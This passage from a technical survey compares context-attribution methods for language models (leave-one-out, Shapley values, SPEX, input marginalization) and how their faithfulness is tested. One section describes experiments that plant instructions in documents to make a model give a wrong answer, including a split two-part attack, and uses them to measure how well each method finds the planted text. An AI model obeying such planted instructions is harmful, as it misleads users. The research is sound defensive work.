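Suppose k passages contain the same fact, where k is at least 2, and any one of them is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is 0. If the passages are added in a random order, only the first has an effect, so each passage's Shapley value is 1/k. In random half removal, each passage is removed independently with probability 1/2, so a passage matters only when the other k − 1 are all removed, which has probability 1/2^(k−1).

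| Interchangeable passages | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Random half removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

The Shapley values always add up to 1, the full effect of the passages. The half-removal scores add up to only 5/16 for five passages, and scores as small as 1/16 are hard to distinguish from noise. If the model instead needs all k passages, the Shapley and half-removal scores are the same as in the table, while leave-one-out gives every passage a score of 1.

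The removal rate can differ from one half. If each passage stays in the input with probability p, each of k interchangeable passages scores (1 − p)^(k−1), and each of k passages that the model needs together scores p^(k−1). *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) used 50% and 10% for p. At 10%, each of five interchangeable passages scores 0.66, but each of five jointly necessary ones scores only 0.0001.

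Suppose each of the other passages is kept with probability p. Leave-one-out is the case p = 1, where all of them stay in. At p = 0, the model gets one passage at a time with no other context, which finds interchangeable passages but misses passages that are needed together. The Shapley value averages a passage's effect over all values of p from 0 to 1, so it gives some credit in both cases.

### How often documents repeat a fact

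Long documents often state a fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in a summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two sets of questions about documents with text, tables and images. In one set, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the test questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. The share was 54% for financial reports, though this comes from only 26 questions. An AI model identified the copies, and human reviewers who checked a sample found some it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

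Yuan and colleagues then masked these facts in the inputs of four models, using questions that the models had answered correctly. The models still answered 76–94% of the questions correctly when only the marked location was masked, but 20–53% when every known copy was masked. So for 41–56% of the questions, masking one location missed a dependence that masking every known copy revealed. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions.

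Removing all copies together is a simple remedy if the analyst can find them. Masking the copies found by automatic detection achieved 78% of the extra effect of masking every annotated copy. A cruder rule, masking every occurrence of a key phrase, lowered survival at least as much but masked three times as much text, much of it unrelated.

### Five copies of a planted instruction

The strongest published evidence against leave-one-out comes from the experiments on TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They planted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. They then used each method to pick the five 100-word passages most responsible for that answer. Precision is the fraction of those five that contained planted text.

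| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1,703–4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 359–645 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4–5 |

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With three other models, precision was 0.15 to 0.36 for leave-one-out and 0.84 to 0.98 for TracLLM. Leave-one-out also had low precision, 0.24 to 0.34, when the attack consisted of five false texts among 50 retrieved ones.

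This is the case of k interchangeable passages with k = 5, so leave-one-out should score every copy at zero. It still did better than chance, which is a precision of about 0.05 for five passages picked at random from a MuSiQue document, presumably because removing one copy makes the wrong answer slightly less likely.

The design also suits testing each passage on its own, since every copy is sufficient by itself. This method was as precise as TracLLM and took about a hundredth of the time. But when Wang and colleagues split the attack into two texts, one giving Bob's favorite phrase and the other telling the model to output it, testing passages individually found only 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. They don't report leave-one-out results for this attack, but leave-one-out should do well because removing either text breaks the attack.

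The experiment provides little evidence about documents with a single source for the answer. Wang and colleagues also ran tests with one planted instruction, in which TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages, but they don't report leave-one-out results for those tests. By the derivation above, leave-one-out should give a single source full credit. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary documents, where leave-one-out failed when the evidence was redundant or the model could answer without it.

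### The price of Shapley values

For n units, the exact Shapley value of unit i is

φ_i = Σ_R [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R and i) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of other units, |R| is the number of units in the set, and v is the output measure when only the units in parentheses are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the units in R come before i. A typical MuSiQue document has about 113 passages, which gives about 10³⁴ possible sets, so analysts average over a few random orders instead.

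Five orders were too few in the TracLLM experiment to reliably give every copy credit. With five interchangeable copies, only the copy that comes first in an order gets credit. A given copy has a (4/5)⁵, or 33%, chance of never coming first in five orders, so about a third of the copies get no credit. With 20 orders, the chance is 1%. This predicts a precision of about 0.67 with five orders and 0.99 with 20, close to the measured 0.68–0.79 and 0.93–0.98.

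Going from five to 20 orders multiplied the time by about four on every dataset, and a single NarrativeQA response took 71 minutes. More copies also require more orders. With ten copies and 20 orders, each copy would have a 12% chance of getting no credit.

TracLLM's search avoids part of this computation. TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the increases, so a copy that comes first in a fifth of the orders scores 1 instead of 1/5 and stands out more clearly from the noise. In one test with false retrieved texts, this averaging raised the precision of TracLLM's Shapley version from 0.78 to 0.90.

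Enouen and colleagues reduced the computation in a different way, for models that generate a new answer from each altered input. Many altered inputs produce an answer the model has already given, so their method stores earlier answers and checks in a single pass whether the model would produce one of them again. It generates an answer word by word only when the check fails. They report that this and other shortcuts cut the time to compute token-level Shapley values from hours to minutes.

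### Searching for combinations

None of these scores says directly which passages work together. For two passages, the number that does is the interaction:

v(A and B) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

If either passage alone is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needs both, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one means the passages have more effect together than their separate effects combined.

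Combinations of units are hard to test because there are so many. With 100 units, there are about 79 million combinations of up to five, and older methods that compute every interaction can handle only about 20 units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search that handles about 1,000 units, assuming that only a few combinations have a large effect.

SPEX writes the output measure as a sum with one term for every combination T of units:

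f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of units in both S and T) × F(T)

Here S is the set of removed units. Each term F(T) is added if S includes an even number of the units in T, and subtracted if it includes an odd number. In both museum cases, the terms for A alone and for B alone are 1/4. The term for the pair is −1/4 if either passage is enough and +1/4 if the model needs both. (The sum also has a term for the empty combination, which is the average output over all possible ablations. It is 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.)

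SPEX finds the large terms as follows:

1. It chooses a structured set of ablations that sorts all the combinations into 256 groups and reveals the sum of the terms in each group. Because few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term.
2. It runs the same ablations again with a few units switched, so that units that were present are now absent and the reverse. This flips the sign of every term whose combination contains an odd number of the switched units.
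3. It repeats step 2 with different units switched. The resulting pattern of flips identifies the combination behind each large term. SPEX takes its switches from an error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, so it can identify the combination even if noise corrupts a few of the signs.
4. It uses three different groupings. When it has identified a term in one grouping, it subtracts that term from the other two, which can uncover terms that were hidden there.

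The number of ablations SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, but it is already about 20,000 for 100 units, compared to 100 for leave-one-out (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, *ProxySPEX*, 2025). In the earlier example of 160 passages and 16,000 tokens, SPEX would take about six hours on one A100 even if every ablation deleted half of the text, while leave-one-out takes 5.8 minutes.

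Kang and colleagues tested how well SPEX predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random ablations of each input. On long inputs, its predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that score units separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence combination was the same three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

Agreement with human annotations is evidence that an explanation is plausible to people, not that it is faithful to the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat set of words, whereas SPEX reports combinations. The annotations therefore can't confirm that the model used the sentences together. The same review notes that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets.

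ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many ablations as SPEX. It relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in two tasks, where the smaller combinations inside a combination with a large term usually had large terms too. For the largest terms, more than 80% of the combinations with one unit fewer were also among the largest. ProxySPEX removes random halves of the input and fits a set of decision trees to the results, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Such trees learn nested patterns from relatively little data. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into the same sum of terms that SPEX uses. About 200 of these terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

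ProxySPEX's predictions for new ablations were about 15% to 25% better than those of a linear surrogate model like ContextCite's. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more ablations after the linear model had stopped, as one would expect if the linear model was missing interactions.

Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂(n) and 8n log₂(n) ablations for n units. That means about 1,300 to 5,300 ablations for 100 units, and at least about 44,000 for the 2,000-sentence document in the previous section. Measuring interactions is therefore practical for a set of retrieved passages, but rarely for every sentence of a long document.

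ProxySPEX assumes that if a combination has a large term, some of its parts do too, and it does worse when this is false. Both museum cases fit the assumption, since the single terms are as large as the pair term. A pure double negative would break it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a review that says an actor's performance "never fails to impress". If removing only "never" or only "fails" made the review negative, and removing both made it positive again, each word's own term would be zero and only the pair would have any influence. In simulations with combinations of five units and no smaller terms, ProxySPEX's trees performed poorly.

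### When the model already knows the answer

A fact that the model learned in training works like another copy of the passage, except that the analyst can't remove it. If the model would answer "nine" with no context, the output measure is 1 in every row of the first table. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and random half removal then all give both passages a score of 0. Using more orders or more ablations doesn't help, because no removal changes the output measure.

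*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, published in July 2026, tested this by adding knowledge to three models through further training on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Without any context, one model's accuracy on related multiple-choice questions rose from 42% to 77%, and another's from 54% to 97%. For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers built a context of six segments, three from the training texts and three from texts the models had not seen in this training. They compared the attribution scores before and after training.

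ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the probability of the response, tended to give lower scores after training. The scores from TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations instead, changed only slightly.

The order of the segments changed as well. The rankings before and after training agreed at only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random rankings of six segments would agree at about 0.31, so the least consistent results were barely better than chance. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on unrelated text, so some of this instability may come from noisy scores or from other effects of the training.

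The study also tested whether the scores could distinguish segments from the training texts from segments from new texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, little better than guessing. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the labels recorded where each segment came from, not whether the model used it. A new segment can be irrelevant to the answer, in which case it should get a low score.

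Wang and colleagues suggest running the model once with no context. If the response is still likely, the model probably learned the answer in training, and low scores don't show that the passages are irrelevant. This check takes only one more evaluation, so there is little reason to skip it. However, it doesn't show whether the model used the passages, since a model that learned the closing time in training may still have taken it from the page.

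*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests what the model used by changing the text instead of removing it. The researchers replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it was following the passages, and if it repeated the original, it was answering from memory. In the museum example, the analyst would change "nine" to "ten" in both passages.

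Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be tested this way came from memory. Leave-one-out scores were poor at identifying them. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, using the scores to pick out the one from memory would work 54% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without any context raised this to 79% on average.

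The choice of substitute value also affects the result. With one model, Abbas and colleagues found that 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model they tested gave both the false value and the one from memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong.

### When zero is the right answer

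Defenders of leave-one-out can reply that its zero scores are correct. The score measures whether the output would change if a passage were removed, and the output stays the same if a second copy or the model's own knowledge is enough to produce it. Yuan and colleagues accept this argument for masking. They think it is correct to call a redundant passage unnecessary, but a mistake to conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the document.

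A user deciding whether to remove one particular document or passage needs leave-one-out scores. If a publisher withdraws a document from a search system, for example, the operator may want to know which answers will change. Leave-one-out measures this directly, while a Shapley value of 1/2 could wrongly suggest that removing a redundant document will matter. Someone shortening a prompt also needs leave-one-out scores, but has to recompute them after each cut, because two passages that both score zero may each be safe to delete alone, while deleting both may lose the answer.

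An investigator cleaning up after an attack needs to find the planted text. If there are five copies and each scores zero, the scores correctly predict that removing any one copy will leave the attack working, but they don't help the investigator find the copies. Similarly, a reader who wants a source for an answer needs a passage that supports it. That passage is still worth citing if another passage repeats it or the model learned the same information in training, even though removing it may not change the answer.

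When two passages contain the same fact, none of these methods can show which one the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that the results of masking one, the other or both are compatible with the model having used either. The analyst could change the two copies to give different closing times and see which time the model gives. That would show which copy the model follows when they conflict, but this may not be the copy it relied on when they agreed.

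## Does an input with a piece missing still show how the model normally behaves?

A leave-one-out score compares the model's output on the real input with its output on an altered one. Language models learn mostly from intact text, so a sentence with a word deleted or replaced by a placeholder may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The output can then change because the model has lost the information in the missing piece, but the model may also be reacting to the broken text itself. The analyst can't tell from the score alone how much each effect contributed.

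Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example from movie reviews. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, but replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. A comma carries no opinion about a film, so the padding token itself probably caused most of the fall to 0.890.

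### Three ways to remove a "not"

Suppose the museum's website says "The museum is not open on Mondays", and the model answers "No" when someone asks whether they can visit on Monday. The table shows the leave-one-out score of "not" for three ways of removing it, using invented probabilities.

| What happens to "not" | Probability of "No" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 0.95 | |
| Deletion | 0.03 | 3.46 |
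| A mask token takes its place | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Likely words take its place, and the analyst averages the results | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Deleting "not" from "The museum is not open on Mondays" leaves an ordinary sentence, so the objection that deletion produces broken text doesn't apply. The score is still misleading, because it compares the statement with its opposite instead of with no information about Mondays.

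With the mask token in place, the input doesn't settle the answer to the question, as should be the case when a piece is removed. But if the model never saw mask tokens in training, it could have given almost any number instead of 0.40. Another model that answers questions just as well might give 0.10 or 0.80.

For the last row, we assume that a second language model proposes "also" (40% likely), "not" (30%) and "usually" (30%), and that the probability of "No" with these words is 0.05, 0.95 and 0.15. All three sentences are natural, but one still contains "not", the word the analyst wanted to remove. If the second model had given "not" a probability of 90%, the score would have been below 0.1.

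### The experiments behind the objection

Researchers often judged importance scores for image classifiers by erasing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how much of that fall comes from the erased images being unfamiliar to the model. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), erases pixels from the training images as well as the test images and trains a new model from scratch. The new model is familiar with erased images, so any remaining loss of accuracy should mostly reflect lost information.

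On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original classifier was right 76.7% of the time. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average color cut its accuracy to 0.5%. A new model trained on such images reached 63.5% on them. Lost information therefore explains only about 13 points of the 76-point fall, though the true figure could be higher because the new model may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored.

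They also built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, removing the useless features quickly lowered accuracy, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five training runs for each combination, or 1,350 runs in total. ROAR also evaluates a scoring method over a whole dataset, so it can't correct the scores for a single response. Like leave-one-out, it can miss the importance of a repeated feature, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone.

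In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found the opposite problem with text, in which the model reacted too little. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They could reduce the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla, to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about passages shrank to 2.3 words on average. People's scores on such questions fell from 81 to 32 when they saw only the reduced versions.

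Confidence on broken text is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has the information it needs. A word can score high because the model reacts badly to gaps, or low because the model remains confident whatever is missing. Feng and colleagues point out that such a low score is sometimes correct. In a question about where the Broncos practiced, "Broncos" was the first word removed, and a low score for it shows that the model was hardly using the team's name.

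### Is the reaction to broken text an error?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that Hooker and colleagues' argument is incomplete. They say that when an analyst replaces some features and a trained model's confidence drops, the replacement clearly caused the drop, even though a different model that had seen such inputs in training might have reacted differently.

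Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers that initialized the network. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. If the analyst scores each word by replacing it with a mask token, every score depends on the model's prediction for a lone mask token, and nothing in the training data could have taught the model what to predict there.

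The gap left by removing text is a problem for someone who wants to know which words the model relied on in the intact prompt, because part of the score may reflect the model's reaction to the gap itself. It doesn't matter to someone shortening a prompt, who will run the model on the shortened text anyway.

### How strongly do models react?

The size of the problem depends mostly on how much text is missing. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how many percentage points of accuracy three BERT-based classifiers lost. BERT also supplied the replacement words.

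| Change to the input | Movie reviews (about 20 tokens) | Sentence pairs (about 24 tokens) | Questions on paragraphs (about 299 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced with a likely word | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half of the tokens deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

These losses also include the effect of missing information, so on average the reaction to a single gap can't have reduced accuracy much, especially in the longer inputs. However, accuracy misses changes in probability that leave the predicted label the same, such as the drop of 0.089 in the comma example.

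Leave-one-out has an advantage here over ContextCite and Shapley values because it removes only one piece of the input at a time. The other two methods handle repeated facts better, but they need inputs with far more text missing. Both can remove whole sentences, which does less damage than removing scattered words, but their inputs still differ from the original much more than an input with one sentence missing.

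Many small deletions can also make newer models less accurate. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed common function words and punctuation from the inputs of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, GPT-4o chose the deletions and was told to remove only what would not alter the meaning. Accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points on an academic multiple-choice test and by 2.8 to 6.1 points on questions about texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The researchers think that models use such tokens to store information about the surrounding text. If so, removing a comma can also disrupt the model's use of the text around it, and a high score for the comma would be accurate but could be mistaken for the importance of the comma itself.

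Removing whole sections of an input can have little effect on a model's accuracy. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, using questions from CLADDER, a program that generates causal reasoning problems. They removed the background conditions, the description of what causes what, or both, which left the problems unsolvable by formal causal reasoning. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Yet omitting a single, seemingly incidental token could dramatically change the answer to a particular question.

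Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned superficial patterns from CLADDER problems in their training data. If so, low scores for the "essential" sentences would be correct, since the models weren't using them. The sensitivity to incidental tokens is harder to interpret, because those tokens could be part of a learned pattern or the gap itself could have disturbed the model. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that models often mishandled a one-word change that altered the meaning of a task, so a low score for "not" may show a real failure to use the word.

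The choice of removal method can reverse a conclusion. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention and compared them with random selections of the same size. They either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with text from other examples. For Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, the high-attention tokens preserved the prediction better than the random ones 86% of the time with deletion, but only 43% of the time with replacement. On long movie reviews, the same model's rate was lower with deletion (71%) than with replacement (92%). For Qwen on sentence pairs, both methods gave about 77%. These tests removed four-fifths of the input, so they are better evidence about heavy ablation than about removing one unit.

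None of these experiments measured how removing one irrelevant passage from a long document affects a current frontier model's behavior, the case that matters most for leave-one-out on long inputs.

### Averaging over plausible replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy called input marginalization. Instead of leaving a gap, the analyst fills it with every word that could plausibly go there and averages the results:

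p(y | x without word i) = Σ_w p(w | the other words) × p(y | x with w in position i)

Here y is the output, and a model such as BERT estimates how likely each word w is. In the experiments, words that people had labelled as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared to 0.175 when a padding token replaced them.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, independently developed nearly the same method, drawing 100 replacement words for each position. They describe a classifier that treats any ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then lower the positive score, while deleting words from a negative review would change nothing, whatever the words meant. Their scores correlated with deletion scores at only 0.25 to 0.60, depending on the task. The correlation was lowest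 for the task of judging whether a sentence was grammatical, as expected if deletion scores partly measure broken grammar.

A low correlation shows that the methods differ, but not which is better. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better than plain deletion. The original evaluation had favored input marginalization because both used BERT to replace words. Under remove-and-retrain, deletion was significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference.

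They trace the main weakness to predictable words. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so nearly all the weight in the average goes to sentences that still contain "hot". The word's score is therefore close to zero for any classifier, and it stayed there even when they randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. BERT's top guess was the missing word itself 49% to 65% of the time, so this affects a large share of words.

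A classifier can depend on seeing the word "hot" even when the rest of the sentence implies it, and the averaged score can't show that. One could still defend these near-zero scores in the same way as leave-one-out's zeros for repeated passages, because the word adds no information to the sentence.

Pham and colleagues did find that filling the gaps helped when many words were missing. LIME normally deletes about half of the words in each altered input, and replacing them with BERT's suggestions gave slightly but consistently better results under remove-and-retrain.

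Replacement also multiplies the computation needed. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues kept only words with a probability above 0.00001, and Pham and colleagues kept the top ten. Even with ten replacements per token, the 9.6-hour job in the earlier example would take four days. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a second model by using the language model's own predictions to calculate how likely each replacement is. They multiply the replacement's probability given the earlier text by the probability of the later text if that word were there. This requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position. They tested the method on seven short prompts and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the predictable tokens again tended to score near zero.

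Whole sentences are harder to replace because a plausible new sentence makes a new claim. If the new sentence gives a closing time of eight instead of nine, for example, the score partly reflects that change. Basu and Chakraborty warn that their filler text can introduce competing signals in this way.

### Blocking attention and training on gaps

Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Each method removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens lowered accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention, and replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than inserting mask tokens. Averaging over replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

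These rankings may not carry over to current language models. BERT and RoBERTa saw mask tokens throughout their original training, but most language models that generate text never do. Basu and Chakraborty report that masking produces degenerate outputs in such models. Blocking all attention to the removed tokens is still possible, but it amounts to deleting them while keeping the other tokens in their original positions, so the remaining text is just as ungrammatical as after ordinary deletion.

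The more thorough solution is to train the model on altered inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. The resulting classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing tokens, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. However, the scores then describe the new classifier, so anyone who wants to explain a model already in use would have to replace it first.

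Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this kind of training part of their definition of faithfulness. In their view, attribution scores are faithful only if they meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict what actually happens when someone alters the input, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included the kind of altered input that defines the scores.

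Under this definition, a token's score in an ordinary language model can correctly predict the effect of replacing that token with a padding token and still not be faithful. The definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's account, which treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. It also rules out many scores that would be useful to someone who intends to make that replacement.

Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition through its training. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct text after mask tokens replace a random share of the words. A mask token therefore comes to mean that there is no information at that position. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the benchmark average of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate how training on masks affects the score, because the models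 differ in many other ways.

Madsen and colleagues score input tokens in Steerling-8B with Integrated Gradients rather than plain ablation. This method adds up the slopes of the output as each token's embedding moves gradually from the mask to the real token. In training, a token is either masked or present, so the model wasn't trained on the blends along this path, although they describe them as states it was trained on. Replacing one token at a time with a mask would fit their validity condition better, but it would require one evaluation per token.

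### Does deleting a whole passage leave ordinary text?

Most of this evidence is about missing words, so it may apply less when ablation removes larger pieces of a long input. Deleting a whole paragraph from a long report leaves a slightly shorter report, and training data contains documents of every length. This argument is most convincing for retrieved documents, since a search can return 19 results as easily as 20. Harbecke and Alt also expected longer inputs to be less sensitive to the loss of single words, and Pham and colleagues' results for paragraphs agree with this.

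The reply fails when other text depends on the missing passage:

- Pronouns: if a page introduces the Harbour Museum and continues with "It closes at six", deleting the introduction leaves "it" without a referent. If the previous paragraph is about an art gallery, the six o'clock closing time now seems to belong to the gallery.
- Numbering: deleting clause 7 of a contract leaves a jump from 6 to 8, and "subject to clause 7" refers to nothing. Renumbering closes the gap, but then the same phrase refers to the wrong clause.
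- Tables: without its header row, a table is a grid of unexplained numbers. Deleting a single cell can be worse, because the rest of the row may shift into the wrong columns and state false values.
- Code: deleting the line that defines a variable can leave a program that no longer runs. If the question was what the program prints, the correct answer is now an error message.

In each case the passage may get a high score even if it contains none of the facts in the answer. Part of that score is legitimate, because the model needed the introduction to know what "it" meant. The analyst can reduce the rest by choosing units that make sense on their own, such as a complete table or function, but this makes the scores less precise.

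The analyst can also use leave-one-out scores to check, without extra evaluations, whether the model reacts strongly to any gap. If it did, irrelevant passages would get high scores too. In the first museum example, the sentences about the opening year and the ticket price scored 0.03 and 0.00, so a general reaction to missing sentences can't explain the 3.00 for the Friday closing time. This check doesn't detect damage specific to one passage, such as a lost table header. If a passage with a header scores high, the analyst can remove its content another way, such as keeping the header and blanking the values, and see whether the score stays high.

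## How is the faithfulness of the scores tested, and how does ablation do?

Researchers usually test attribution scores by removing the units that a method ranks highest and checking whether the response becomes much less likely. Nobody knows the true scores for a real language model, so these tests can only compare a method's scores with how the model behaves when text is missing.

### Removing the units in order

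Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a toy model that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its input has four units, and its output is

f = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

where each x is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The model only adds, so the correct scores are the four weights, and a faithful method ranks the units 4, 2, 1, 3. Removing them in that order gives this curve:

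| Units removed | Output | Fall from the full input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4, 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Comprehensiveness is the average fall over the N steps:

comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without the k highest-ranked units) ]

Here it is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75. A higher value is better, because a large early fall means that the output depended on the top units.

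Sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-ranked units first. The falls are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. Lower is better, because a small fall means the remaining top units are enough to keep the output. Both measures are versions of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Instead of computing a curve, some studies remove or keep a fixed share of the units, such as the top 20%.

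The deletion score is the area under the output curve, and lower is better. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives 0.375. Insertion starts with every unit missing and restores the highest-ranked units first, so the output rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The area under this curve is 0.625, and higher is better.

Small choices in these tests can affect leave-one-out's results. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank units by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. In the first museum example, they would remove the weekday closing time (−0.12) before the opening year (+0.03), even though the closing time worked against the answer. They also never let the deletion curve rise after it falls, so it would stay flat even if removing the weekday closing time made "nine" more likely.

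### Predicting random removals

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking. To test the sizes of the scores, the analyst removes random sets of units and compares the actual fall with the fall that the scores predict, which is the sum of the removed units' scores. Shilpika and colleagues use a measure called infidelity, the average squared error of these predictions:

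infidelity = average over random sets S of [ Σᵢ∈S sᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without S)) ]²

Zero is a perfect result. The analyst can also calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual falls. Correlation ignores errors of scale, so a method whose scores are all double what they should be can still have a correlation of 1.

If every random set contains exactly one unit, leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero, because each score equals the drop in output it is meant to predict. This isn't guaranteed for larger sets. In another toy model from Edin and colleagues, the output is 0.7 if unit 1 or unit 2 is present, plus 0.3 if unit 3 or unit 4 is present. Removing any single unit changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out scores are zero. The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The table gives the infidelity of both methods, averaged over all sets of each size.

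| Units removed together | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

Leave-one-out therefore does better when the test removes one or two units of text, and Shapley values do better when it removes three or four. Correlation would not help here, because it is undefined when every prediction is zero.

The deletion order has the same problem. The four leave-one-out scores are tied, so the units are deleted in an arbitrary order, and comprehensiveness averages 0.42. With Shapley values, units 1 and 2 are deleted first, which gives 0.60, the highest value possible for this model.

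### Why the tests are partly circular

A removal test favors methods that resemble it. Edin and colleagues mention the objection that such a test is itself an attribution method, so a good result may show only that the two methods are similar. If an analyst found the removal order with the highest comprehensiveness and presented it as an explanation, no other explanation could score higher on comprehensiveness, even if the order did not describe how the model processed the intact input.

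Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about leave-one-out and LIME in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Both methods compute their scores from falls in log-probability, so a test based on log-probability gives them an unfair advantage. For that comparison, the researchers instead have the model write a new response and use a second model to judge whether it still implies the original sentence. This test still removes text, so it takes away only part of the advantage.

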